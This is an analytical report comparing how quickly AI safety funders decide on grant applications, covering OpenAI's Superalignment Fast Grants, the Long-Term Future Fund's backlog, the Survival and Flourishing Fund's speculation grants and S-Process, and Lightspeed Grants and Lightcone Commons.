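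Legal exposure causes some of the delay after approval. Foreign nonprofits require extra due diligence, some countries have rules on receiving foreign money, and for-profit companies add complexity. The funder writes less about reputation as a reason for taking time, but it clearly worries about how its money looks. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the funder said its equity in AI companies would go to a malaria charity by default, so that nobody could tie its AI policy grants to a financial interest. Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post argued for care because he thought the funder's past grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". But reviewers with more time would not necessarily have predicted how OpenAI would develop.

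Large grants also commit the funder for years. In 2026 its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If either grant failed, the loss would be more than 300 times the size of an average Fast Grant. That risk is a good reason to spend months reviewing a $70 million proposal but has little bearing on a request for $120,000.

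### OpenAI's four weeks

On December 14, 2023, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a research call named after the COVID-19 programme (Aschenbrenner, 2023). OpenAI offered $10 million, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, for research on how to keep AI systems safe once they are more capable than humans. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could ask for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. OpenAI described the application as simple and promised an answer within four weeks of the February 18 deadline.

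| Event | Date | Days since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | December 14, 2023 | 0 |
| Deadline | February 18, 2024 | 66 |
| Last day for the promised answer | March 17, 2024 | 94 |
| Oxford engineers announce their grant | November 13, 2024 | 335 |

If OpenAI kept its promise, applicants would have waited at most 28 days if they applied on the last day and at most 94 if they applied on the first. If applications had arrived evenly, the average maximum wait would have been 61 days, about the same as the two months Open Philanthropy later gave itself to decide on full technical proposals. OpenAI could call this fast because it measured the wait from the deadline, whereas the COVID-19 programme had measured it from the date of each application.

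OpenAI's reviewers probably had a hard task. The success rate was below 2%, according to *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, 2024). If the average grant was $250,000, the budget would have covered 40 grants, which implies more than 2,000 applications. Reviewers also couldn't rely much on applicants' records in the field, because OpenAI had invited people with no experience of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend).

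It isn't clear whether OpenAI met its March 17 limit. The Oxford announcement came 269 days after the deadline, but it doesn't give the decision or payment date, and a university may publicise a grant long after hearing about it.

The call had a single deadline, in February 2024, so researchers who missed it couldn't wait for the next round, as they could with a funder that runs one every six months. By November 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company, was preparing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but Manifund found no way to apply to it for AI safety work.

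### The UK institute

The UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, also ran a scheme called Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants in 2024 and 2025. The name alone doesn't show how long applicants waited.

The AI Security Institute has used a two-stage application for its research funding. It first asks all applicants for a statement of eligibility and an expression of interest, then invites shortlisted applicants to submit a full application. Those applicants can work closely with the institute's research sponsors to improve their proposals before the final assessment.

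This kind of help could rescue a good idea from a poor first draft, especially for people who have never applied for a government grant. It also adds a round of meetings and revisions to the wait. Staff who have spent weeks improving a proposal may find it harder to reject, so it would be better for the institute to have other people make the final decision.

The institute now also has the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers include OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences. Like Coefficient Giving, the institute has funded a programme much larger than its early fast grants or anything most small funders could run.

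### Other funders in 2026

Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, closed its call for proposals on trustworthy AI on May 17, 2026, and its call on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, on May 26. It had planned to decide on both in the summer. By November 1, 168 and 159 days after the deadlines, Manifund had found no announcement of any winners. The foundation may have told applicants privately, since funders often wait to publish a list until they have signed the contracts. A third call, on safety in systems of several interacting AI agents, closed on August 9, with decisions due in the autumn.

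The Foresight Institute, which funds AI work connected to its centres in San Francisco and Berlin, closed a call on October 31, 2026 and expects to decide about three months later, around the end of January 2027. Its grants are typically $30,000 to $100,000. Coefficient Giving also allows itself about three months for most capacity-building applications, which can be for much larger sums. Our founders would at least find Foresight's fixed date easier to plan around than Tailwind's "rapid decision".

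The GTR AI Safety Fund asks for less at the start, only a CV and a proposal of one to three pages. Its 21-day target for initial feedback matches the limit for a first answer in Coefficient Giving's governance call. The fund has €50 million to spend over three to seven years and lists four people on its team. It launched on September 14 and had been open for seven weeks by November 1. By then, only its earliest applicants could have tested the 21-day target, and a backlog would take longer to show.

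## The Long-Term Future Fund and its backlog

The Long-Term Future Fund's backlog is unusually well documented because its managers wrote about it openly. The fund belonged to EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds, which says it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and August 2026. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The fund could support anything that might improve the long-term future, including work on pandemics, but in its last few years it focused mostly on AI. It specialised in small grants to individuals and new organisations, so our two founders would have been fairly typical applicants.

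### How the fund decided

In 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund took applications in three rounds, and five volunteer managers decided on them. Asya Bergal became chair in February 2021 and pushed to accept applications at any time, as she describes in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), written as she prepared to step down. She thinks the change brought in good projects that other funders missed because they had deadlines or narrower interests. She estimates that only about 10% of the fund's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy.

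In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, Zhang (2023) and his fellow managers answered public questions about the fund. By then, one manager investigated each application, and in most cases only the chair checked the result. More managers rated an application if the grant was large or close to the funding threshold. After an approval, staff at Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed EA Funds, did the due diligence and made the payment. The fund's published response times seem to cover only the decision.

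Most managers worked on the fund for 3 to 10 hours a week alongside other jobs. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, estimated that the fund had the equivalent of about 1.5 full-time staff and made about 250 grants a year. He guessed that the Open Philanthropy team closest to it in scope made 350 to 450 grants with seven or eight full-time staff. By these rough figures, the fund made about three times as many grants per person, although Open Philanthropy's grants were much larger and presumably took more work.

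### Promised and actual response times

| Date | What the figure is | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Target with the new rolling applications | Most within 21 days, all within 42 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | Measured median | 29 days |
| 2023 | Measured mean for all years so far | 54 days |
| September 2023 | Promise on the website | Within 8 weeks, typically 4 |
| September 2023 | Zhang's summary of the latest check | Median about a month, mean about two |

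EA Funds set a 21-day target in 2021 and also hoped to answer urgent requests within a few days. The fund's median was 29 days, so it didn't decide most applications within the target, but it came close to the "typically four weeks" later stated on its website.

The mean of 54 days is more worrying because it implies that some people waited for many months. If the mean and the 29-day median covered the same applicants, the slower half must have waited at least 79 days on average. The two figures cover slightly different applicants, though, and Bergal warned that the mean was very unstable. She attributed the longest waits to a small number of applications. But if 95% of applicants had waited 30 days on average, the other 5% would have needed to average about 510 days to raise the mean to 54. If the slow group was 20% of applicants, its average would have been 150 days.

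These figures also combine acceptances with rejections. A manager can reject a hopeless proposal in minutes, so founders with plausible proposals probably waited longer than the median.

### The September 2023 dispute

When someone asked about delays, Zhang gave the figures of one and two months and called them "obviously very bad". Ryan Carey replied under Zhang's post that the website still promised an answer within eight weeks. He had gathered that applicants could pass that deadline, send several emails and wait weeks longer to find out what was happening. He wanted the fund to publish its actual response times. He added that if its managers "can't even get it together on a basic level", donors who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should look elsewhere.

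The managers disagreed about how fair this was. Zhang thought it was very fair and suggested that donors consider Manifund, which he believed was faster. Bergal said it was "real bad" that the form still promised eight weeks. She thought the fund should return to rounds if it couldn't hire more full-time staff within a few months.

Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, thought the criticism was unfair. He had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and doubted that they were generally faster. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund evaluated more than 1,000 applications and recommended over 300 grants, with mostly part-time people and while accepting almost any kind of proposal at any time. Parikh still agreed that the fund could be much quicker.

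A commenter with experience of nonprofit fundraising guessed that a two-month turnaround was faster than that of 80% of foundations. Carey answered that the fund's breadth was impressive, but that people would still judge it harshly if it struggled to provide its basic service, and that it was failing to meet a standard it had set for itself. One manager blamed a roughly fivefold rise in volume. Another commenter replied that the rise had lasted between eight months and two years, which was long enough for the fund to adapt, for example by automating deadline reminders. Zhang said the fund already had automated reminders, but in his experience, once a manager had ignored one deadline, it became easier to ignore the next.

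The fund may well have been faster than most foundations, but nobody in the discussion had good data. Parikh said it was hard to find out how much other funders had done over the same period. The comparison also matters less to someone who has planned around a promised date.

Carey's complaint about wrong dates was the easiest to fix. Parikh and Zhang agreed that the fund should set more accurate expectations, though they doubted that doing so would have increased its impact by more than 10%. For a fund giving away about $9 million a year, even a 2 or 3% increase would have justified the effort of editing a web page. Bergal had already changed the application form to warn that the fund might miss applicants' own deadlines and to suggest that people with urgent requests also apply elsewhere, but the eight-week promise had stayed on the website.

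### Where the time went

The fund received 211 applications in 2020 and made 34 grants. Between March 2022 and March 2023, it received 878 applications, or about 17 a week, and made 263 grants. If Habryka's figure of 1.5 full-time people is right, the fund had about 60 working hours a week, or about three and a half hours per application for reading, calls, emails and everything else.

By Little's law, 17 applications a week and a mean wait of 54 days imply about 130 pending at any time, while a mean wait of 21 days would imply about 50. At three and a half hours each, one person working full time could get through the other 80 in seven weeks. The fund didn't hire someone to do this, but a hire would probably have needed longer, because the applications left in a backlog are presumably harder than average and every finished investigation still had to go through the chair.

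Bergal describes herself as a bottleneck. The chair's job had once been mainly to assign applications, but Bergal also came to track deadlines and check most decisions, while holding a job at Open Philanthropy. Managers kept leaving to concentrate on their main work, and each replacement added to her workload at first because she spent more time on applications that a new manager was investigating. The fund particularly wanted experts in technical AI safety, but Bergal wasn't convinced that people doing good research should take on grantmaking as well.

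Rolling applications made this harder. When applications came in rounds, part-time managers could set aside a busy period for each one. Now they had to work steady hours and track a separate deadline for every applicant. Applications could still arrive in bunches, for instance when many participants in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, wanted funding to continue their projects. Those applications were urgent and better than usual.

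Then money ran short. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to the field, collapsed in November 2022. As a result, more people applied to the fund, and at least one manager was busy with the aftermath. By September 2023 the fund was holding applications that met its old standard but not its new, higher one, hoping for donations and trying to find other funders for them. Zhang was putting fundraising ahead of quick replies.

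If a project was good enough but the fund had no money for it, more reviewers would not have shortened the applicant's wait. The fund could have told such applicants that it would pay for their projects if donations came in, and let them decide whether to keep waiting.

The backlog also reduced scrutiny of grants. Habryka said the managers were so overwhelmed that they hadn't had much time to discuss grants with one another, so disagreements rarely surfaced. Bergal thought the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". To save time, she stopped requiring detailed reports on grants, which made it harder for outsiders to check the fund's choices. She saw no particular reason to think that its decisions had got worse. Still, the managers may have discussed an application that took three months less than they would have in a 2020 round.

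A former manager, commenting on Bergal's post, was uneasy about busy people with little training or supervision moving money mostly within their own social circles. The commenter wanted the fund to hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise.

### What a quick look could miss

The Long-Term Future Fund published several lists of fictionalised applications that it had narrowly accepted or rejected. One list contains nine applications, for amounts between $6,000 and $175,000. The managers didn't reveal which ones they had accepted or why, as a commenter complained, so we can only infer what they weighed from the details they included.

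Almost every applicant on the list has a good record. A reviewer with five minutes would see papers, growing organisations and sensible topics, and might approve all nine for a total of $566,000. The reasons for doubt are mostly in the details:

- One applicant wants $25,000 to finish a book on international law and catastrophic AI risk. Other funders paid for earlier sections, so the reviewer has to judge whether the author would finish it anyway.
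- A community group in Southeast Asia requests $50,000. It has grown from 20 to more than 250 participants and says that 45% of its contacts stay engaged. A reviewer would need to know what "engaged" means, and whether any of these people went on to work on AI safety.
- A researcher asks for $40,000 to study how coalitions form in AI governance. The applicant's record includes an interview series and student groups, and respected researchers will act as mentors. A call to the mentors could establish how much time they have actually promised.
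- A doctoral student wants $175,000 for three years of work on predicting how AI systems behave. The summary is full of technical language, and it would probably take a specialist to tell whether there is a good idea behind it.

The smallest of these grants is $6,000 for someone with a full-time industry job to spend weekends replacing parts of a neural network with readable programs. A fast decision makes sense because an hour of checking might cost a few per cent of the grant, and little would be lost if the project failed. The three-year doctorate warrants at least a specialist's opinion.

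Managers also had to settle how much to pay, and arguing about it took time even when everyone liked the project. Zhang said the fund normally offered about 70% of what the person would otherwise earn, which could put a graduate student's stipend far above academic norms. Paying the academic rate would leave that student worse off than the fund's other grantees. The commenter who complained about the missing verdicts asked whether some applicants would have passed if they had requested 10 to 25% less. Telling applicants when a smaller request would pass could turn some slow borderline decisions into quick approvals.

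### Closure in August 2026

The fund had become much smaller by the time it closed. Manifund counts 100 to 200 grants a year up to 2024 but only 20 in 2025, worth $1.2 million. EA Funds also paused its grantmaking at some point. In its *Evaluation Process Update*, posted after the pause, EA Funds still welcomed applications from individuals and groups that weren't charities, which would have included our founders, but asked them to allow extra time.

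The Long-Term Future Fund's lead explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* why the managers were stepping back. Few others funded AI safety when the fund started, but by 2026 several organisations were making many grants in the same areas. The managers also had other work they considered more valuable.

Another reason was that some of the grants the lead found most exciting created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which EA Funds was by then part of. These included grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to policy. They took a disproportionate amount of time, and the lead had begun to avoid considering projects that the Centre would find hard to handle. Slow replies to applicants were not among the reasons given.

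The fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers set aside three-quarters of the money for existing applicants and similar projects, and passed most pending applications to Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors fund projects together. The rest of the money went to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched the same month.

### The Transformative AI Fund

The new fund also takes applications at any time and mostly makes grants below $150,000. The main difference is that its head, Lowe Lundin, works on it full-time. EA Funds began recruiting a full-time associate, who would spend more than 80% of their time on grantmaking.

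The outgoing lead was sceptical of full-time grantmaking. According to the closing post, people who only make grants lose touch with research and with running organisations, so they find it hard to back good ideas that others overlook. The old fund had deliberately relied on people who did such work themselves. The argument is reasonable for difficult proposals, but much of the backlog came from missed deadlines and unanswered emails, which someone working regular hours can handle. A full-time team could manage the queue and pay part-time experts for opinions on the hard cases.

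Lundin, who is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, may still be short of time. If applications came in at the 2022–23 rate and took three and a half hours each, they would fill about 60 hours a week, which is too much for one person but manageable for two.

At the launch, EA Funds declined to publish a target until it could commit to one, and warned that the first few months would be slower. The new fund's current target is six to eight weeks, at least twice the 21 days that the old fund set for most applications in 2021. EA Funds has promised to include response times in its quarterly reports, the first of which is due before the end of 2026.

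According to Manifund, neither a report nor any of the new fund's grants had appeared by November 1, 2026. The new team may still have made grants, because EA Funds had not yet published third-quarter grants for any of its funds. Donors also have no outside assessment of the new fund. Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to donate, says in *Effective Altruism Funds* that it relied on the old fund after evaluating it in 2023 but has not yet evaluated its successor.

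## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and its speculation grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the same application form for slow and fast decisions. A group of evaluators spends months comparing the projects in a funding round, while a single person can quickly approve a speculation grant, a choice the evaluators judge later. An application normally reaches the evaluators only after someone has approved a speculation grant for it.

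### How the S-Process divides the money

"S-Process" is short for Simulation Process, the fund's method for combining several people's opinions into one list of recommended grants. The organisers and Jaan Tallinn, who provides the money, choose the evaluators, whom the fund calls Recommenders. Twelve Recommenders took part in 2025, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Six worked in the main track and three each in tracks on freedom and fairness.

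Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good an extra dollar would do at every level of funding, rather than voting on applications or proposing grant sizes. Suppose an evaluator has $160,000 to allocate and likes two projects. She values the first dollar to a testing lab at 1, with the value of further dollars falling steadily to zero at $200,000. She values the first dollar to a training course at 0.5, falling steadily to zero at $100,000. The software gives the lab the first $100,000, because up to that point its next dollar is worth more than the course's first. It then splits the remaining $60,000 evenly. The lab gets $130,000 and the course gets $30,000, and one more dollar would be worth 0.35 at either.

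With several evaluators, the software simulates them taking turns, each giving to the best remaining opportunity according to their own curves. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has been an evaluator in four of the fund's rounds, describes this step in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), which is about a newer platform that uses the same method. Tallinn also draws curves for how much he wants to defer to each evaluator, and in 2025 he could adjust the final amounts.

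An applicant therefore needs one strong supporter more than general approval. In 2025 the AI & Democracy Foundation was recommended $195,000, all from the fairness track. The fund slightly offsets this reliance on a single supporter with a simulated evaluator that averages everybody's curves, which accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended that year.

The evaluators revise their curves as they talk to one another and can't change them after the final meeting. These discussions can catch mistakes. In 2026, one experienced evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could do anything useful with more than $1.7 million. After a colleague objected, the evaluator raised the limit for some applicants. Someone who thought he might be that evaluator later commented that the figure had made more sense in context.

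### Five months by design

Applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round closed on April 22. The fund expected to announce its recommendations in September, 132 to 161 days later, and then planned to pay the grants by the end of the year. A project that applied on the last day and received its money on December 31 would wait 253 days.

The long wait was therefore planned. Zach, a 2026 evaluator, also put the gap between deadline and decision at five months in *SFF is very suboptimal*, a post he wrote while the round was still under way. He pointed out that facts and plans change in that time, and that some projects can't start without a year's funding.

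The fund has also made its main rounds less frequent. It ran two a year from 2020 to 2023, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and one a year after that. With one round a year and about five months of evaluation, a project that becomes ready at a random time waits about 11 months on average for a decision. One that just misses the deadline waits about 17 months. Two rounds a year would cut the average to about eight months. The three smaller rounds added in 2026 don't help most AI safety projects, since they cover climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

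The fund asked each evaluator for 30 hours of work, which is only about 80 minutes a week over the five months. Fast Grants' reviewers each spent a similar 20 to 40 hours, and most of that scheme's decisions probably took no more than two weeks. The fund's evaluators have a harder job, because they compare all the projects with one another and may want to talk to applicants. But if 30 hours were really enough, they could finish in a month or two by setting aside a day a week.

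### What went wrong in 2026

In practice, 30 hours wasn't enough. The organisers had about 200 proposals in 2026, up from about 120 in 2025, but didn't increase the nominal workload. Twelve evaluators working 30 hours each would have had three hours per proposal in 2025 and 1.8 in 2026. The 2026 figure is about half of what the Long-Term Future Fund's managers had for much smaller grants. Mowshowitz has always spent more than 30 hours on a round, sometimes several times as many. He still felt short of time in 2026 and thought the process "was clearly breaking down".

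Zach complained that the organisers had asked evaluators to spend one hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and scoring their interest in each, which works out at 18 to 24 seconds per application. He said the software sometimes deleted his notes. He thought he hadn't read any application in full because they were so long, and said evaluators often relied on AI summaries instead. He also said that most of his colleagues had never evaluated grants before and got little training, and that nobody at the fund was responsible for following applicants from year to year.

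The organisers admitted some of this in a reply to his post. They found one case in which the software had replaced one of Zach's notes with an older version, and three in which it had cut a note short. A bug had also made it impossible to finish skimming the applications, but it affected only three of them and lasted less than a day after somebody reported it. They conceded that their software wasn't consistently up to standard, and planned to interview evaluators after the round about what to fix.

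The organisers disputed other points, saying that evaluators had to skim all the proposals but form opinions on only 50, and that they could divide up the deeper investigations among themselves. They also defended the long application form, saying a shorter one would bring in more low-effort applications, which would compete with the serious ones for attention.

A long form may well deter careless applicants, but it does so by taking up everyone's time, and Zach believed it deterred promising projects too. Asking for so much information is also hard to justify if evaluators then read a summary. The fund could use a short form for the first decision and request the rest only from projects that pass. However, a commenter used to NIH applications of more than 100 pages thought this form was much easier.

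Another 2026 evaluator endorsed all of Zach's criticisms, and Mowshowitz called the specific ones valid. None of the three thought the fund should stop. Zach guessed that its grants did over half as much good as a better system could do with the same money, and Mowshowitz's overall view was positive. Their criticisms weaken the usual defence of a slow process, since applicants wait five months without getting that much scrutiny.

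### One person with a budget

To compensate for its slow rounds, the fund gave about 20 people a combined $4 million in 2022 to distribute between rounds, according to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka designed the system. By February 2025 there were about 40 of these people, called Speculators, with around $20 million between them. The fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* lists a typical budget of $400,000 per Speculator and an average of about $500,000. Tallinn funds these grants as well.

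A speculator can approve a grant alone and only has to tell the others. The fund warns that these choices reflect individual speculators' judgment and may not match its long-term vision. Its early grants included $150,000 and $190,000 for a Language Model Safety Fund, but also $30,000 for a maths circle in Oregon and $20,000 for a Cave Exploration Society.

In principle, a speculator can decide within a week of the application, but the fund doesn't promise an answer by a set date. Most grantees receive the money within a month of approval. If everything goes well, the whole process takes about five weeks.

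Speculators also have a reason to wait, because their budgets are limited and a better project may turn up just before the round's deadline. The fund says that some hold back until they can see who else has applied. For the main 2026 round, speculators could approve grants until May 6, two weeks after the deadline. The organisers reported that speculators approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026. They gave no figures for other months, but the total suggests that many decisions came close to the cut-off. A project that applies in November may not get serious attention until spring.

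The two founders who want $120,000 could use this route once they had a fiscal sponsor. They would have to fill in the whole form, because the fund wants more information from applicants who are in a hurry. Suppose they applied on April 1, 2026. If a speculator approved the application within a week, they might have the money by early May. If nobody had approved it by May 6, they would probably have missed the main round. A speculator could still choose them in June or October, which would put their application into the following round, so they would have to decide for themselves when to give up.

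Applicants might also get much less than they asked for. The fund's 2025 list has 88 recommendations, and 82 of those projects had already received a speculation grant. The median speculation grant was $40,000, and only 21 were for $120,000 or more. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got a $20,000 speculation grant and a total recommendation of $754,000. Of the $34.33 million recommended in the round, $6.15 million (18%) had already been paid out as speculation grants. A small speculation grant gets a project into the round, but $20,000 and the chance of more in September isn't enough for founders to leave their jobs.

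### What "over 95%" means

The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds received a speculation grant. This figure covers only evaluated applications, so it isn't necessarily the success rate for everyone who requests a speculation grant.

But this figure doesn't tell the founders their chances of getting a speculation grant, because it counts only applications that the evaluators considered, and a speculation grant is the normal way to reach them. Evaluators can also add applications, although they rarely do. If 1,000 projects applied, speculators approved 190 and evaluators added ten, 95% of the 200 projects considered would have a speculation grant, but only 19% of applicants would have received one. The figure would still be 95% if speculators had approved only 19 projects out of 10,000 and evaluators had added one.

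In 2025, most of the selection seems to have happened before the evaluators started. They considered about 120 proposals, and the fund lists recommendations for 88, or roughly three in four. So for a new project, a single speculator's decision probably matters more than the months of evaluation that follow. That decision may also get less scrutiny, since the speculator doesn't have to persuade anyone else.

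### How the evaluators settle a speculation grant

The evaluators' later judgment determines how much more money the grantee receives. Suppose a project has received a speculation grant of $Y, and the evaluators recommend $Z in total. The fund then recommends a further payment of

max(0, Z − Y)

so the project ends up with whichever of the two amounts is larger. Three cases from the fund's 2025 list show how this works.

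| Organisation | Speculation grant (Y) | Recommendation (Z) | Further payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDNA | $80,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,420,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Open Memetics Institute | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $235,000 | $85,000 | $0 | $235,000 |

The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute kept $150,000 more than the evaluators thought it should have.

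The speculator's budget changes too, through what the fund calls an impact future, an entry in its records that is converted into a new budget based on the evaluators' later opinion. In the fund's example, a speculator named Alice has $200,000 and approves $50,000 for the Beta Institute, leaving $150,000. In the next round, the evaluators judge how valuable that $50,000 was. The software counts the most valuable dollar in the round as worth $1 and every other dollar as worth less, and Beta's $50,000 comes to $33,000.

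Tallinn then decides how much money to put into refilling all the speculators' budgets, and the software divides it in proportion to these values. In the fund's example, he provides three times the total value, so Alice's grant earns her 3 × $33,000 = $99,000. Her new budget is

$200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000

None of this money goes to Alice personally. It only determines how much she can recommend in future.

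Whether her budget grows depends on how much Tallinn provides as well as on her judgment. If he provides three times the total value, she breaks even when the evaluators value her grant at 33 cents on the dollar. If he had provided only as much as the total value, the same grant would have earned $33,000 and left her with $183,000. Her share would also shrink if other speculators had made better grants.

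### What the check rewards

If the evaluators had thought the grant to Beta worthless, Alice would have $150,000 left to allocate and Beta would still have its $50,000. The check limits how much money a poor judge controls in future, but it doesn't recover what she has already given away. The fund's recommendations also aren't binding, and it warns that it may not complete all of them. If it paid a speculation grant and then withdrew its recommendation after the round, it could hold back only the money it hadn't yet paid.

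In 2025, speculation grants exceeded the final recommendation for seven of the 82 projects, by a total of $590,000, or about 8% of the speculation money those 82 had received. The fund's $590,000 figure comes entirely from those seven projects, so it apparently leaves out projects that received a speculation grant but no final recommendation. If 95% of the 120 or so proposals had a speculation grant, there were about 30 such projects. At the median of $40,000 each, they would have received another $1.2 million or so. Neither sum was necessarily wasted, because the evaluators may have been wrong or may have preferred other projects.

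Speculators who want larger budgets have to predict what the evaluators will like. The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises them that the best way to grow a budget is to choose grants that the next round will value highly, though they are free to spend on other things. This incentive discourages careless grants and favours to friends. It also discourages backing projects that most evaluators would find odd, even though one person acting alone is better placed to do that than a group. The evaluators change from round to round, so a speculator can't simply learn one person's preferences, but some people are both speculators and evaluators. Five of the nine evaluators who made their names public in 2025 were also on that year's public list of speculators. The fund excludes an evaluator's own opinions when it settles that person's speculation grants, but it can't do much about colleagues who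 think alike.

The evaluators also mostly have to predict how a project will turn out. If our founders received their $120,000 in early May for six months' work, the evaluators would finish in September, before the tool existed. They would know whether the founders had hired well and made a reasonable start, but they would have to guess the rest, as the speculator did. The fund may use later rounds to reassess work it has funded, but the settlement of Alice's budget depends only on the next round. A second settlement two years later, based on what the project had produced, would test her judgment better, though it would take more of the evaluators' time.

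The check is also almost entirely limited to grants that a speculator approved. About 40 speculators decide separately, so a project that most of them dislike can still get a grant from one, and the evaluators will review that choice afterwards. But if all 40 pass over a good project, the evaluators don't have to look at it, and no speculator's budget shrinks. The fund allows evaluators to read applications without a speculation grant, so giving each evaluator five of these at random would be an easy way to measure how often speculators miss good projects.

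## Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, has twice tried to run a grant round like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's in far less time. His team helped develop the software for the fund's S-Process. Their first attempt, Lightspeed Grants, ran a single round in 2023. Their second, Lightcone Commons, opened in July 2026 and had decided its first grants by mid-November. In both schemes, several evaluators rank projects, while a few people with their own budgets can fund urgent ones sooner.

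### What Lightspeed promised

Lightspeed took applications for 30 days, until July 6, 2023. Lightcone Infrastructure said the form should take one to two hours and welcomed requests from $5,000 to $5 million. It held weekly calls where people who tend to put off or overthink applications could fill in the form together. Hack Club Bank would act as fiscal sponsor for successful applicants who needed one, so founders could apply without first setting up a legal entity.

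Applicants would hear around the start of August, about 60 days after applying if they applied at the opening and about 30 if they applied on the last day. Those who needed a faster answer could tick a box for a "venture grant" and expect a decision within 14 days of applying. Speculators from the Survival and Flourishing Fund decided on these early grants and paid for them from their existing budgets. One reader thought the name Lightspeed should be reserved for money that arrives in about 24 hours.

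About five evaluators judged the applications in the full round. The funders assigned each evaluator a budget, and each evaluator set the order in which to fund applications from it. The software then adjusted for evaluators funding the same group. If four evaluators each gave $1,000 to one group, the group got $1,000 rather than $4,000, and each evaluator got $750 back to spend on their next choice. The software repeated this until almost nothing was left to refund.

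A commenter later called this a strange method for a scheme meant to be fast, because one missing input can delay the whole calculation. Habryka replied that the early grants were the fast part and he knew of no quicker way to decide on a grant.

### Whether the answers came on time

| | Promise | Habryka's later account | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early grants | Answer within 14 days of applying | Everyone heard within two weeks | On July 29, 23 days after the deadline, the organisers told over 200 applicants that early granting was over |
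| Full round | Answer around the start of August | On the promised date, or a week or two later | The July 29 email forecast August 14; one applicant's email went out on August 8; a commenter remembered much longer delays |

The July 29 email is hard to reconcile with Habryka's account of the early grants. Everyone who applied by the deadline should have had an answer by July 20, and if they did, the organisers had little reason to write nine days later. They may have sent an earlier message, or Habryka may have been thinking of the people who got an early grant. He had been less sure of this promise from the start, and warned that keeping it might mean rejecting many people.

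His account of the full round is better supported. The organisers' email bounced, but they had sent it on August 8, only about a week after the start of the month.

A later top-up may explain why someone else remembers a longer wait. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists 95 Lightspeed grants worth $9.62 million, in two tranches. The first was about $5.7 million, close to the advertised budget of $5 million. Habryka says more money then came in and his team reversed some rejections. Of the 95 projects, 27 received nothing in the first tranche, and many others got more in the second. An applicant rejected in August and accepted later could fairly call the decision slow, even if Lightspeed had first answered on time.

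The commenter who remembered the delays still thought the organisers had handled timing better than other funders, because they had named a date.

Our two founders could have done well out of Lightspeed. The median grant was about $55,000, but 25 projects got $120,000 or more.

### What the speed cost

Lightspeed paid its five evaluators $20,000 each. Habryka estimates that the round also took about eight months of his team's time. Much of that time was his own, which he valued at roughly $700,000 a year to the organisation, though he drew no salary. If all eight months had been his, the staff time would have been worth about $470,000, bringing the round's total cost to about $570,000, or 6% of the money granted. The actual cost was presumably lower because his colleagues did part of the work. Fast Grants' costs were less than 3%, but its reviewers were volunteers.

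Applicants submitted about 600 requests totaling around $150 million. Habryka found $15 million to $20 million worth of grants that he would have made by his usual standard, and guessed that with more time he could have found another $5 million to $10 million. This is a rare estimate of what a quick review misses. But the round didn't have enough money even for the projects he had already found, so more time would have improved the choice of projects without increasing the number funded.

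Lightspeed never ran a second round, mainly because nobody funded the administration. Habryka thought further rounds would need about $500,000 a year. Open Philanthropy told his team that it would fund only their work on LessWrong, and soon stopped funding that too. FTX was also suing the team, which made it harder to give out millions of dollars.

Lightcone Commons charges funders a fee to cover these costs. On top of their grants, funders pay 3% to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose recommendations they follow, with discounts for large donors. On $20 million of grants, the platform's 3% would bring in $600,000, more than Habryka had wanted for a full year of Lightspeed.

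The 2% rewards evaluators for attracting money, whether or not their grants turn out well. Funders can correct for this by reading an evaluator's reasoning closely, and Habryka recommends that those who don't already trust anyone in the round spend about ten hours doing so. A funder who brings a trusted evaluator could finish in two or three hours.

### Splitting the bill

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes the allocation with two rules. Funders pay for what they value most, and when several want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round. In its example, one funder wants to support a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone.

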